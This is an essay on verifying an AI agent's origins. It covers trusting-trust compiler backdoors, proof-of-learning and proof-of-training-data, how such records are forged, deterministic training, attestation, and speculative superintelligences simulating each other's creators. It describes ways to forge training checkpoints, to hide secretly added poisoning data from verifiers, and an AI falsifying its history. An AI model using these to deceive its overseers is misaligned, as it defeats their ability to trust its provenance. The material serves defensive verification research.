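Programmers write human-readable source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the file a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) explained how to hide a back door that no one could find by reading source code.

Thompson changed the compiler for the C language so that it recognized the program that checks passwords at login. Whenever it compiled that program, it added code that also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change, which had the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once and installing the result, he could delete both changes from the source. The source code of both programs was then clean, but compiling it still produced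 a login program with a back door and a compiler that inserted both changes.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to run code from an untrusted author, and that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. He didn't explain how to find out whether they deserve that trust. Origin verification is one proposed way to find out.

### Checking software by building it again

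Programmers have since found ways to check more than Thompson expected. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. As Lamb (2021) explains in *Reproducible Builds*, independent builders can then compare their results. If someone breaks into a distributor's servers and slips a back door into the executable, the altered version will no longer match what the others built.

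In May 2026 Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, began to keep new packages out of the collection it tests for its next release if their builds aren't reproducible, though there would be exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Reproducibility varies widely in other software. A February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) says that over 90 percent of more than 80,000 packages in a collection called Nix build reproducibly. It also summarizes a study of 2,000 software projects with instructions for building a Docker container, a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. Only 56 percent of the projects produced a container, and only 2.7 percent of those containers were identical when rebuilt. Changing the build settings raised that share to about 21 percent.

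Reproducibility protects users only if somebody rebuilds the software, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist. Rebuilding also does not detect Thompson's attack if all the builders start with the same corrupted compiler, because they get the same corrupted result.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a solution from an idea Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's developers say they used it to compile its own source. A tester compiles that source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program will look nothing like the suspect executable, because two compilers rarely translate anything the same way, but it should behave as the source specifies. The tester then uses this new program to compile the same source again. If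 the suspect compiler has no hidden changes, the second result matches it bit for bit, because two programs that behave identically have translated the same source. If the suspect contains Thompson's changes, the second result lacks them and the files differ.

Wheeler proved that the method works under certain assumptions. The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input, and the second compiler must have no hidden trigger that affects this test, though it can be slow or even malicious in other ways. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted. The test detected the corruption.

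A match shows that an executable corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source to see whether it is malicious. In 2024 a maintainer of the compression library xz hid a back door in the library's official release files. Rebuilding the library from those files would have reproduced the back door.

### How to check a training run

A model's weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network does, are a little like an executable, and its training data and code are like the source. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the computer measures the model's errors on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. A verifier could repeat the whole process, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Verifiers therefore re-run only part of the training.

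*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic procedure for developers to prove that they trained a model, for example after somebody stole it. The developer saves a checkpoint, or copy of the weights, every k steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each step, and a hash of those examples. It then signs the record and can have it timestamped. If the data is private, the developer can publish only the hashes and reveal examples when the verifier asks. The hashes prevent the developer from inventing data afterward to fit the checkpoints.

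The verifier first checks the starting weights, using a statistical test if the developer claims that they were random. It then loads a checkpoint and repeats the next k steps with the recorded examples and settings, producing weights W′. The segment passes if W′ is within a tolerance δ of W, the developer's next checkpoint. To save computing power, the verifier re-runs only the segments in which the weights changed most, where Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to be easiest to detect.

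Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. The existing model then needs its own record, and so does every model it came from. An agent like A that had rewritten itself many times would need a chain of records, one for each rewrite.

### Forged training records

The tolerance δ is necessary because repeating the same steps on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same weights, but the tolerance also helps forgers. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack that begins with a stolen model's final weights. The forger picks a starting point and places fake checkpoints along a straight line between the two, spaced much less than δ apart. The forger then alters the training examples so that they barely change the weights. When the verifier re-runs a segment, the result is within δ of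 the next fake checkpoint, so the verifier accepts it.

Fang and colleagues found that this attack worked only if the verifier chose lax settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10 percent tolerance. They then devised attacks that needed less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. They also showed that a forger can control which segments the verifier checks, because the verifier looks at the largest changes. The forger can include a few large, genuine updates and hide the false ones among the small updates. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without better understanding how neural networks learn. For example, it is unknown whether someone who already has the final weights can find another valid path to them with less computation than training requires.

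Proof-of-learning aims to make forgery at least as expensive as honest training. This may deter a model thief, but a developer that wants to hide what it trained on has already paid for one training run and may be willing to pay for another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which requires the verifier to reject any false account of the data that a forger could feasibly compute, however expensive.

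Their main new test uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the developer really used d when it claims, M should jump at the next checkpoint and then gradually fall. The verifier can test a small sample of examples from every segment and save full re-runs for the suspicious ones. The developer also has to commit in advance to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so that it can't choose an order that steers training toward particular weights.

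Choi and colleagues saw this effect in GPT-2 and in models with up to 1 billion weights, and their checks added as little as 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. They presented the method as a starting point, without a proof of security. It is better at catching a developer that skipped some of the declared data than one that secretly added more. The declared examples still produce the expected jumps when data is secretly added, and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the method rarely detects such additions. This weakness is serious because a few data points can be enough to plant a back door in a model, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes.

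The method also requires the verifier to see confidential data and weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the method doesn't cover training whose data the developer can't fully know beforehand, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train agents.

### Making training exactly repeatable

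If a verifier could reproduce the weights exactly, it wouldn't have to allow a margin of error that forgers could exploit. The main obstacle to exact reproduction is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs, the chips used for training, split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. They may also treat numbers very close to zero differently, or generate different random numbers from the same seed. Over thousands of steps, these small differences lead to different weights.

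Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, rewrote the mathematical operations so that all supported types of hardware perform them in the same order and round them in the same way. They also made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. They then trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which took 48 GPUs about a month. They published the data and code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer, by doing the 48 GPUs' calculations one after another, and check that the result is identical.

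Replaying all 80,957 steps would take one ordinary computer far too long, so the plan is for many volunteers to share the work. They have to replay every step before anyone can be sure the whole record is true, because a step that nobody replays could have been altered to include the data for a back door.

On the six machines the developers used, exact repeatability made training about five times slower than with standard optimized software. Partly because of this slowdown, they trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as a similar model, OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B scored lower on average. A company competing to build the most capable model would probably not accept training this slow unless a customer or government insisted.

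Liu and Sharma offer an alternative that needs much less computation. Their software adds a signed entry to a record at every training step, containing a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. Each entry must continue from the one before. The software also re-runs randomly chosen steps during training. If it re-runs 1 percent of them and the developer has falsified k steps, the chance that it misses them all is 0.99 to the power of k, which is about 37 percent for 100 false steps and less than 1 percent for 500. Re-running 1 percent of steps caught nearly all the data substitutions that were large enough to poison a model effectively. In tests on a model with 2 billion weights, the software made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

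However, the software runs on the developer's own computers. To stop the developer from tampering with it, Liu and Sharma rely on a deliberately scrambled program that is supposed to be too hard to alter or imitate. They call this an engineering assumption, and it seems a weak one against a superintelligence.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A mathematical proof could remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machine, and a zero-knowledge proof could do so without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of inference, which show that a particular model produced a particular answer, from proofs of training, which show that the developer carried out each training step correctly, using data and weights whose hashes it had fixed beforehand. The developer can combine the proofs for each step into one certificate for the whole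 run. Other proofs establish only one property of the training, for example that the developer added a declared amount of random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data.

Proving every training step would come closest to verifying a model's origin, but it is still very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Open-1B has. At one second per step, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training contained would take 22 hours, even for the smaller model. The largest models today are far bigger than Open-1B.

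*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this computation by leaving the training steps out of the proof. An auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the finished model predicts them. Proving the operations covered by the paper's benchmarks took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but the proof gives no evidence of what happened during training, so two models with very different histories could pass the same test. The method is closer to code inspection than to origin verification, even though its name refers to training.

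### Connecting verified weights to a running agent

Even with a perfect training record, an agent needs to know that the model in the record is the one it is talking to. A developer can begin by signing its model, which involves computing a hash of the weights file and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the developer approved that exact file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature alone is no evidence of how the developer made the model, because a developer can also sign a model that has a back door.

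Hardware attestation can show that a particular machine loaded a particular file. Some processors contain a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash together with a random number the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of code inspection, which is that an agent can send one program and run another. It works only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key from the chip. Attestation also can't show what the agent's owner is running on other machines.

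An agent identifier is a lasting name tied to a cryptographic key, which lets others recognize the agent when they meet it again. A company or public authority can add credentials, which are signed statements of facts such as who operates the agent and what it may do on the operator's behalf.

Suppose two companies' agents are negotiating a sale. The buyer's agent sends a random number, and the seller's agent signs it to prove that it holds the key for its identifier. The buyer's agent then checks who issued the seller's credentials and whether they are still valid. Next, it requests an attestation and compares the hash of the running model with the one the developer signed. If the developer also published a training record, the buyer's agent can check that the record ends with the same weights, which completes a chain of evidence from the training data to the seller's agent.

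The chain may still miss things that affect the seller's behavior. An operator can change what an agent does by giving it new instructions, tools or stored memories without changing its weights, so the attestation has to cover these too. The attested machine might also be relaying messages from an unverified program elsewhere.

All of this depends on institutions that both sides already trust. The two companies may use the same chipmakers and credential issuers, but B has no reason to trust a certificate from a company on Earth. B would have to verify the issuer's origin too, and A could have forged the issuer along with the rest of its own history.

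### What a true training record leaves open

If every check on a training run succeeds, the verifier knows that this code, data and starting weights produced this model, but may still not know how the model will behave. Donaghy and colleagues say that a full audit doesn't remove a model's biases, although it lets auditors know what could have caused them. Open-1B's training data contained roughly 300 million documents, more than any group of auditors could read closely. A developer could put harmful examples in the declared data, much as the xz maintainer put a back door in the official release. Even someone who had read everything would need to test the model to learn how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

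The record can also be selective. Suppose a developer trains 20 models from different random seeds, finds that most of them fail a safety test, and releases one that passes. The record of that model's training can be entirely accurate but omit the other 19 models, whose results would have shown that the released model may have passed by luck. The training data may also include text written by another AI model whose training nobody recorded.

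The developers' intentions are even harder to recover. A training record might show that they removed a set of safety examples halfway through, but not why. They might have found that the examples were duplicates, or wanted the model to do better on a commercial benchmark. The weights would be the same either way, but the reason could matter a great deal to a stranger judging what kind of people built the model. Knowing their intentions wouldn't be enough to predict the model's behavior, since even models from one developer can differ, but it would help show what they were trying to build. Emails and meeting notes might reveal some of their reasons, if the developers kept them and wrote honestly. The LessWrong proposal would instead have B simulate the developers and watch them make their decisions.

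## Simulating the birth of an AI agent

B would run a birth simulation of the years in which A's developers built A, so that it could watch them make their decisions. Nobody seems to have worked out a detailed method, but much of what B would have to do follows from the task.

### From a starting date to a range of agents

B first has to choose a starting date. If the simulation starts five years before A's creation, it has little time to drift away from real events, but B needs to know a great deal about the world at the starting date, including half-finished research and people's private plans. If it starts 50 years before, the simulation can produce the research and the plans itself. B also depends less on A's account of the final years, which A probably has the most reason to falsify. But over 50 years, chance events are much more likely to send the simulated world in a different direction.

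B then fills in whatever the record leaves out. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) discusses the similar problem of bringing dead people back by simulating the world they lived in, and suggests filling the gaps in what is known about them with random noise. In a single run this is only a guess, but B can draw different values in each of many runs, so that the variety in the results reflects how much B doesn't know. Suppose the record doesn't show whether a laboratory's director was cautious or reckless, and B thinks two thirds of people who get such jobs are cautious. B would make the director cautious in two thirds of the runs. It would also have to draw related unknowns together, because a cautious director probably hired cautious staff.

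At the end of each run, B classifies the new AI, for example as a conditional cooperator or an agent that always defects. B throws out runs that contradict what it already knows. If old light from Earth shows no nuclear war in the century before A's creation, B can ignore every run that contains one. The remaining runs show what kinds of agent such a world tends to produce and how often it produces each.

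B can also choose which moments to simulate most often. A commenter on *Our Reality* (Miller and Turchin, 2025), a LessWrong post arguing that humans probably live in a simulation of this sort, described importance sampling, in which the simulator does few runs from moments when small changes don't affect the outcome and many from moments when they do. Suppose 80 percent of histories stay calm, and B knows that those nearly always lead to a faithful successor. The other 20 percent pass through a political crisis, after which only half lead to one. The overall rate is 90 percent, and B can estimate it about three times as precisely by starting all 1,000 of its runs from the crisis as by spreading them over all histories. When it combines the results, B must account for the crisis occurring in only a fifth of histories.

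### The range of agents and the one that exists

Suppose B does 1,000 independent runs and 900 of them produce a faithful successor. The standard error of that 90 percent is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or just under one percentage point. With 10,000 runs it would be 0.3 points. The standard error measures only random variation between runs. If B's simulator makes people slightly kinder than they were, every run has that same bias, and doing more runs won't correct it.

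Finding out which history really happened is much harder. If A's character depended on k yes-or-no details that B doesn't know, there could be up to 2^k different histories. With 10 details there are 1,024, and if all are equally likely, 1,000 random runs have a 62 percent chance of including the real one. With 20 details there are more than a million histories, and the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. With 100 details there are about 10^30, and B has practically no chance. Even if one of the runs did follow the real history, B wouldn't know which one.

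Turchin and colleagues note that even the most advanced simulation can't predict the real world exactly, because of quantum uncertainty and complexity. B can add random numbers to its simulation to get the right range of outcomes, but it has no way to choose the numbers that would reproduce what actually happened.

B may not need to know which of the possible histories produced A. If 90 percent of them lead to a faithful successor, B can be about 90 percent confident in A, as long as A is a typical result. A might not be typical, because it is an agent that went looking for a partner. If every unfaithful agent looks for partners to cheat, and only half of the faithful ones look for partners at all, the faithful share among the agents B meets drops from 90 percent to 82. If the simulated runs split evenly between agents that would cooperate and agents that would betray B, B learns almost nothing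 from them about what to do, and has to find out more about the actual people who built A.

### How well AI models predict particular people

Researchers now use language models to build "digital twins", which are designed to answer new questions as a specific person would. In the best-known experiment, published in 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from self-reports by about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced people's answers to a long-running American survey about 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

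Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) showed in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a twin can get a high score of this kind while capturing very little about the individual. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. If most people give similar answers, a predictor that ignores the person and always gives the average will look accurate. This predictor beat the AI models in all four of the public datasets they examined. The models' predictions accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 percent of the variation in people's deviations.

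Some of that variation is unpredictable because people don't answer consistently. In one of the datasets, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart, and 61 percent of the variation was stable between the two occasions. The model captured about 5 percent of the variation, less than a tenth of what a perfect predictor could have captured. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and a general description of their character is little help in predicting either.

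More information about the person helped somewhat. In another dataset, the share the model captured rose from 0.1 percent with no description to 2.2 percent with basic demographics and 4.4 percent with a full record of earlier surveys. When Ahn and colleagues matched each model's predictions to the wrong person, the share fell almost to zero, so the models were using some information about individuals. A simple statistical method captured 9 percent from the same records, though it had also seen how other people answered each question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) likewise suggests that the difficulty lies in how a model uses a person's record as well as how much the record contains.

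The most telling result for B came from one dataset, where training the models further on human answers made the simulated population look much more like a real one but made the predictions for specific people worse. The spread of the predictions rose from 63 percent of the human spread to 93 percent. But the part of the variation that the model captured, counting only people's stable reactions to particular questions, fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

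Other studies had similar results, with exceptions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, and found that their answers mostly stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 did better, but only on some traits. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, which improved predictions for new participants and new experiments.

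This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the models studied are older than today's best and B might simulate brains instead of asking a language model to play a role. But B would face the same shortage of information if it had to rebuild A's creators from their messages and research papers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that no set of inputs fully captures a person. How much this matters depends on what shaped A. B could approximate much of A's character from average behavior if it came from the ordinary habits of thousands of engineers, but would need to simulate one director accurately if it came from that director's decision to overrule a safety team.

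### Tallinn's search for distant partners

A superintelligence might simulate the births of other agents even if it never expected to meet them. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, described how this could happen in *Why Now?* (2012), a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He wanted to explain the coincidence that people alive today seem to have been born just before the singularity. He used "singularity" to mean an explosion of machine intelligence that begins when people build a computer able to design better computers, and that might transform the whole universe. Tallinn compared the coincidence to winning a lottery. Someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but at odds of one in 10^60 they should suspect that they have misunderstood the rules.

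He told the story as a cartoon about Fred, a programmer who hears on the news that programmers may decide the fate of the universe. Fred sets off to question the professor who said so and meets several strangers interested in philosophy. A driver stuck in traffic tells him that most people on a road are in the slow lanes, because slow lanes hold more cars, so people should generally expect their own experiences to be common ones. A pool player explains that physics seems to be computable. If it is, a person's mind is an algorithm that could run on other hardware without feeling any different.

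Fred then spends a day in a sleep laboratory. Afterward, a scientist tells him that there were two of him, in two identical rooms, and that the laboratory has since merged them. Fred hadn't noticed anything. Tallinn concluded that it makes no sense to ask which room Fred was in, and applied the same reasoning to a universe so large that it contains many copies of the Earth. Finally, a waiter offers Fred the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument as a menu from which he has to choose one dish. The three options are that almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of history, that almost none of them want to run such simulations, or that we are almost certainly living in one. Tallinn found the first two hard to believe.

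He still needed a reason for anyone to simulate the early 21st century so often, and he proposed that superintelligences would be lonely. The era after the singularity should last at least a trillion trillion times as long as the era before it, and superintelligences may well want to find one another and talk. Light would seem slow to minds that think very fast, and light from the most distant regions will never reach them. Traveling to find company would waste a great deal of energy. But if the universe is computable, a distant superintelligence is the product of a computation that another superintelligence can run locally. If two of them each talk to an accurate simulation of the other, the result could be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

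Each superintelligence has to work out whom to simulate, and Tallinn proposed that it use a tree search. It simulates one history up to the creation of a superintelligence, then goes back one step, changes something and runs forward again. Then it goes back two steps and does the same. The histories branch from a shared past, which it computes only once, saving a lot of work. If every branch splits in two at each stage, the first four stages contain one, two, four and eight civilizations. Eight of these 15 are at the last stage before the singularity, and however many stages there are, slightly more than half of all the simulated civilizations will be at the last one. On this account, Fred's place in history isn't special, because simulators produce enormous numbers of moments like his.

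Unlike the agents in the LessWrong proposal, Tallinn's superintelligences receive no origin data and have never heard from the partners they simulate. So a superintelligence might have a rewarding conversation with a simulated partner that doesn't exist outside the simulation. It would also have to assume that the real partner, if there is one, was simulating it in return. These problems seem serious to me if the two are supposed to make a deal, but less serious if the superintelligence only wants to learn what other minds are like.

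A LessWrong commenter objected that if the number of simulated people grows exponentially until the singularity, a typical one should live a fraction of a second before it, yet we seem to be years or decades away. How close to the singularity a typical simulated person lives depends on how often the tree branches. A simulator has little reason to branch in the last second, since the resulting AIs would be almost identical. But even if the number of branches only doubled every year, only about one simulated moment in a thousand would fall more than ten years before the singularity.

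### Mapping potential rivals

The same commenter asked why superintelligences would use much computing power on people from before the singularity, when they would presumably be more interested in each other. Another commenter answered that origins matter to anyone who wants to know what other superintelligences might be out there. In 2011, a year before the talk, that commenter had proposed that superintelligences would simulate their origins to keep expansionist aliens from eating their civilization. Because the purpose is defense, the simulator doesn't need a partner that simulates it in return, and even a good estimate of the range of possible rivals would be useful.

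Turchin and colleagues call such runs "singularity simulations". They suggest that an AI might use them to learn what other AIs exist in the universe, to trade with those it can't contact, or to estimate how many are dangerous. They distinguish simulations of a real past civilization from those of civilizations that merely could have existed. B would want the first kind when it examines A, but an agent mapping unknown rivals can only use the second.

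In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin argued that an AI that wants to know what it may encounter should first simulate a sample of evolved species and see what they build, because far fewer kinds of minds could evolve biologically than could exist as superintelligences. They imagined a paperclip maximizer doing this to decide how many resources to devote to weapons, and perhaps to avoid wars and arrange trades by working out other agents' values in advance. It would run more simulations of civilizations that arose early, because their AIs would have had time to occupy more of the universe. It could save computing power by faking most of history and the distant stars, and it would probably stop each simulation before the superintelligence appeared.

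The argument works only if knowing which species created an AI reveals a lot about what that AI is like. If one species can easily produce thousands of very different AIs depending on small accidents, even a complete catalogue of species would leave the AI uncertain about what other AIs are like. Miller and Turchin listed several ways they could be wrong. Game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to each other, an AI might be able to estimate the range of other AIs without running any simulations, or intelligent life might be so rare that the AI will never meet a rival.

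One commenter pointed out that engineers don't simulate cars and airplanes molecule by molecule, and that much coarser simulations, perhaps without conscious people in them, might be enough to predict roughly what AI humans would build. Another compared the scheme to studying human psychology by looking at the single-celled organisms that humans evolved from, and preferred to prepare for an unknown superintelligence by building weapons and studying advanced game theory.

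The page *distant SIs* on the website Arbital advised developers not to let an AI model distant civilizations at all unless they were extremely confident in the AI, because it might end up simulating a hostile superintelligence that escapes. This is sensible advice today, when no urgent problem requires an AI to think about aliens. But origin verification requires each agent to study the other's creators. If A's creators had permanently ruled out such thoughts, A could never study B's creators, and B might discover this when it simulated A's.

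### Plausible partners and the real one

The strongest criticism of simulating strangers came from a long 2024 argument about a plan to protect humanity from AI. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a LessWrong post by David Matolcsi (2024), proposed the plan. It imagined that humans survive in some branches of a quantum multiverse and are killed by AIs in others. The survivors could simulate AIs that have just taken over, and reward any that leave humanity one planet with ten planets in the real world. An AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation might then decide that sparing humanity is a good bet. The survivors can't see the AIs in the other branches, so they have to guess what those AIs are like.

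One commenter objected that there are too many possible AIs to simulate. If it takes 100 bits to specify which AI humans end up building, the survivors would need about 10^30 simulations, more than they could ever run. Matolcsi answered that each group of survivors could use a quantum process to choose one AI at random. Different groups would choose different AIs, so across the multiverse each AI would be chosen about as often as it really occurs.

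Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a deeper problem remained. He asked readers to imagine a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Anyone can invent an arrangement of molecules that looks right for the gas today, but hardly any of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backward. If just 100 molecules all began in the left half of the chamber, only about one in 2^100 of the arrangements that look plausible now could have come from that beginning. Simulators who invent a plausible human civilization face the same problem, and Soares argued that what they could offer the real AI shrinks exponentially with the number of bits they have wrong.

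He also didn't think starting the simulation a little earlier would help much, because the simulators would still have to make up how the gas was arranged ten minutes ago. To get close to the real range of histories, he suggested, they might have to start near the Big Bang, when the universe was simple enough to describe briefly. For B, an earlier start would give a longer history of people who might have existed, but it wouldn't replace the missing information about the creators.

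Matolcsi replied that his plan never needed an exact copy of the real AI. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and lives in the real world, while another wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation, and neither can tell which situation it is in. Each may give up a planet, even though their worlds are very different. Soares answered that the real AI could be confident it was real, because simulators would have an enormous number of possible AIs to choose from and would be very unlikely to have picked that one. Matolcsi thought the AI was no better than the simulators at judging which worlds are real, so it couldn't use the details of its own world as evidence that it was real. They discussed a $100 bet to be decided by judges, but didn't resolve the disagreement.

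Another commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that a simulation that gets our civilization wrong may accurately simulate a different one, and that if enough civilizations run simulations, each civilization will be simulated accurately somewhere.

Even if these replies save Matolcsi's plan, B can't use them. They work by spreading bets over many AIs, so that it doesn't matter which simulation corresponds to which AI. B is dealing with one particular agent and loses if that agent betrays it. A mistaken picture of A doesn't help B, even if it accurately describes an agent in another galaxy. The objection is even stronger against Tallinn's conversations, since a superintelligence that never hears from its partner has nothing to correct its guesses with. B at least has A's record, which could supply many of the missing bits if the record is accurate.

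Soares's gas example also suggests when B could do without those bits. Nearly every plausible arrangement of the molecules gives the same pressure, so an engineer can predict the pressure without knowing where any molecule is. If almost every plausible version of a civilization would likewise pass on a tendency to cooperate to its AI, then plausible creators are good enough. B needs the real creators if the tendency varies from one version to another, as the position of a single molecule does between arrangements.

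### Are we in a birth simulation?

Tallinn and *Our Reality* also argued that we may be living in such a simulation ourselves. Such arguments are called anthropic because they use the existence of observers as evidence about the world. The researcher Stuart Armstrong examined Tallinn's version soon after the talk and found that it depends heavily on assumptions that the anthropic reasoning doesn't supply.

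Armstrong used the self-indication assumption, a rule for adjusting the probability of each possible world to take account of one's own existence. If a world has probability P before the adjustment and contains n observers whose experiences can't be told apart from one's own, the rule multiplies P by n and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For someone who sees no rings around their planet, n excludes people who do see rings around theirs, even if there are billions of them.

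Armstrong showed that the rule has no further effect once one knows how many observers like oneself exist. Suppose a population was 3 in the past. Between past and present, and again between present and future, it rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, with equal probability. Someone who learns that the past and future populations are both 3 should think a present population of 4 twice as likely as one of 2, because it would contain twice as many observers. But someone who already knows that the present population is 4 should think 3, 4 and 5 equally likely for the future.

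He then compared several possible worlds. In one, simulators run Tallinn's tree, and eight civilizations are at our stage of development, the last before the singularity. Another has the same eight, but the tree branches once more after our stage. A third has eight separate, parallel histories instead of a tree. All three contain the same number of civilizations like ours, so the self-indication assumption doesn't favor any of them over the others. It does count against worlds with fewer civilizations at our stage. Anyone who concludes that we are at the tips of the tree must have other reasons for doing so.

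One could get the desired answer by assuming that worlds with very large total populations are unlikely to begin with, since the second and third worlds need more people overall than the first. But Armstrong noticed that superintelligences might simulate only the people close to the singularity and use statistics for everything earlier. Such a world has many people like us and a small total population, so it would be more probable than the tree unless one assumed that it was very unlikely to begin with. That assumption is awkward for a supporter of birth simulations, because the LessWrong proposal, which starts only a few decades before the AI, describes almost the same kind of world. At the extreme, the rule strongly favors a world where a superintelligence does nothing except simulate you, over and over, and only that world's low initial probability keeps it from being the most probable.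 Armstrong doubted that probabilities in such problems mean anything, and thought that only the decisions matter.

Tallinn called everything in the talk a hypothesis and acknowledged that in an infinite universe it may be impossible to say that one kind of experience is more common than another. He also advised people to keep living as if the world were physical. If simulators are watching, they presumably care what happens, and if some of our copies live in the real universe, their choices have real consequences.

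Miller and Turchin were more worried, and followed up with *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to whoever might be running our world. Some commenters on *Our Reality* worried that a simulation loses its value once the people inside guess what it is. If so, B would have to stop any run in which A's creators began to discuss the idea. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people in real civilizations also come to suspect, wrongly but reasonably, that they are in a simulation, and that this suspicion may influence the AI they build. If A's creators had that suspicion, B's simulated versions of them should have it too.

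## What the simulations would cost

The LessWrong proposer expected that B could simulate A's creators and the people they argued with "a few million times" using much less computing material than it would need to simulate A itself, or to carry out a pact in which both agents rewrote themselves. Nobody in the thread gave numbers for either side of the comparison.

Two agents can't cooperate if checking each other uses up more than cooperation would gain them, as Wei Dai noted in the post that began the thread. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth only one point more to each agent than mutual defection, so checking has to use up less than that. Dai wanted a method that took fewer resources than joint construction. In Tim Freeman's version of joint construction, A and B would watch a new agent being built, and it would then take over A's resources. Dai thought this so demanding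 that even superintelligences might do it only when the stakes were high.

### Bostrom's estimates

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that an advanced civilization would easily have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors. It contains the best-known estimates of the computing power needed to simulate people. Engineers had already reproduced the retina's contrast enhancement, and scaling up the computation this took to the whole brain gives about 10^14 operations per second. A second estimate, based on the number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and how often they fire, gives 10^16 to 10^17. The true figure could be higher if the chemistry inside each synapse matters, or lower if much of the brain's activity only compensates for unreliable cells. Simulating sensory input would add almost nothing, since the senses deliver at most about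 10^8 bits per second.

Bostrom then estimated how many operations it would take to simulate all human mental history, assuming 100 billion people who lived 50 years each, at 30 million seconds per year. He gave the total as 10^33 to 10^36, but his factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37, 15 times as much. The error doesn't affect his argument, because he estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10^42 operations per second. It would finish even 1.5 × 10^37 operations in 15 millionths of a second.

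The figure for the planet-sized computer is a rough estimate from a 1999 working manuscript by Robert Bradbury, and it assumes nanotechnology that nobody has built. Known physics would allow much more computing power. Bostrom cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Bostrom (2025) returned to the question of how much computing power the simulations would need in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, but he gave no new totals and relied on ways of leaving out detail.

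### Simulating 30 years of human history

Suppose B simulates ten billion people for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, using 10^16 operations per second for each person. One run takes 10^10 × 10^9 × 10^16 = 10^35 operations, and 1,000 runs take 10^38. A planet-sized computer could do that in a ten-thousandth of a second. If B also had to simulate the chemistry inside synapses, and each brain then took a million times more operations, the 1,000 runs would take 100 seconds.

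B would have to wait longer than this for an answer, because each simulated moment depends on the one before. If B simulates each brain in one-millisecond steps and computes a million steps per second, 30 years of history will take about 12 days. B can run all 1,000 simulations in parallel in that time, using one ten-billionth of the computer.

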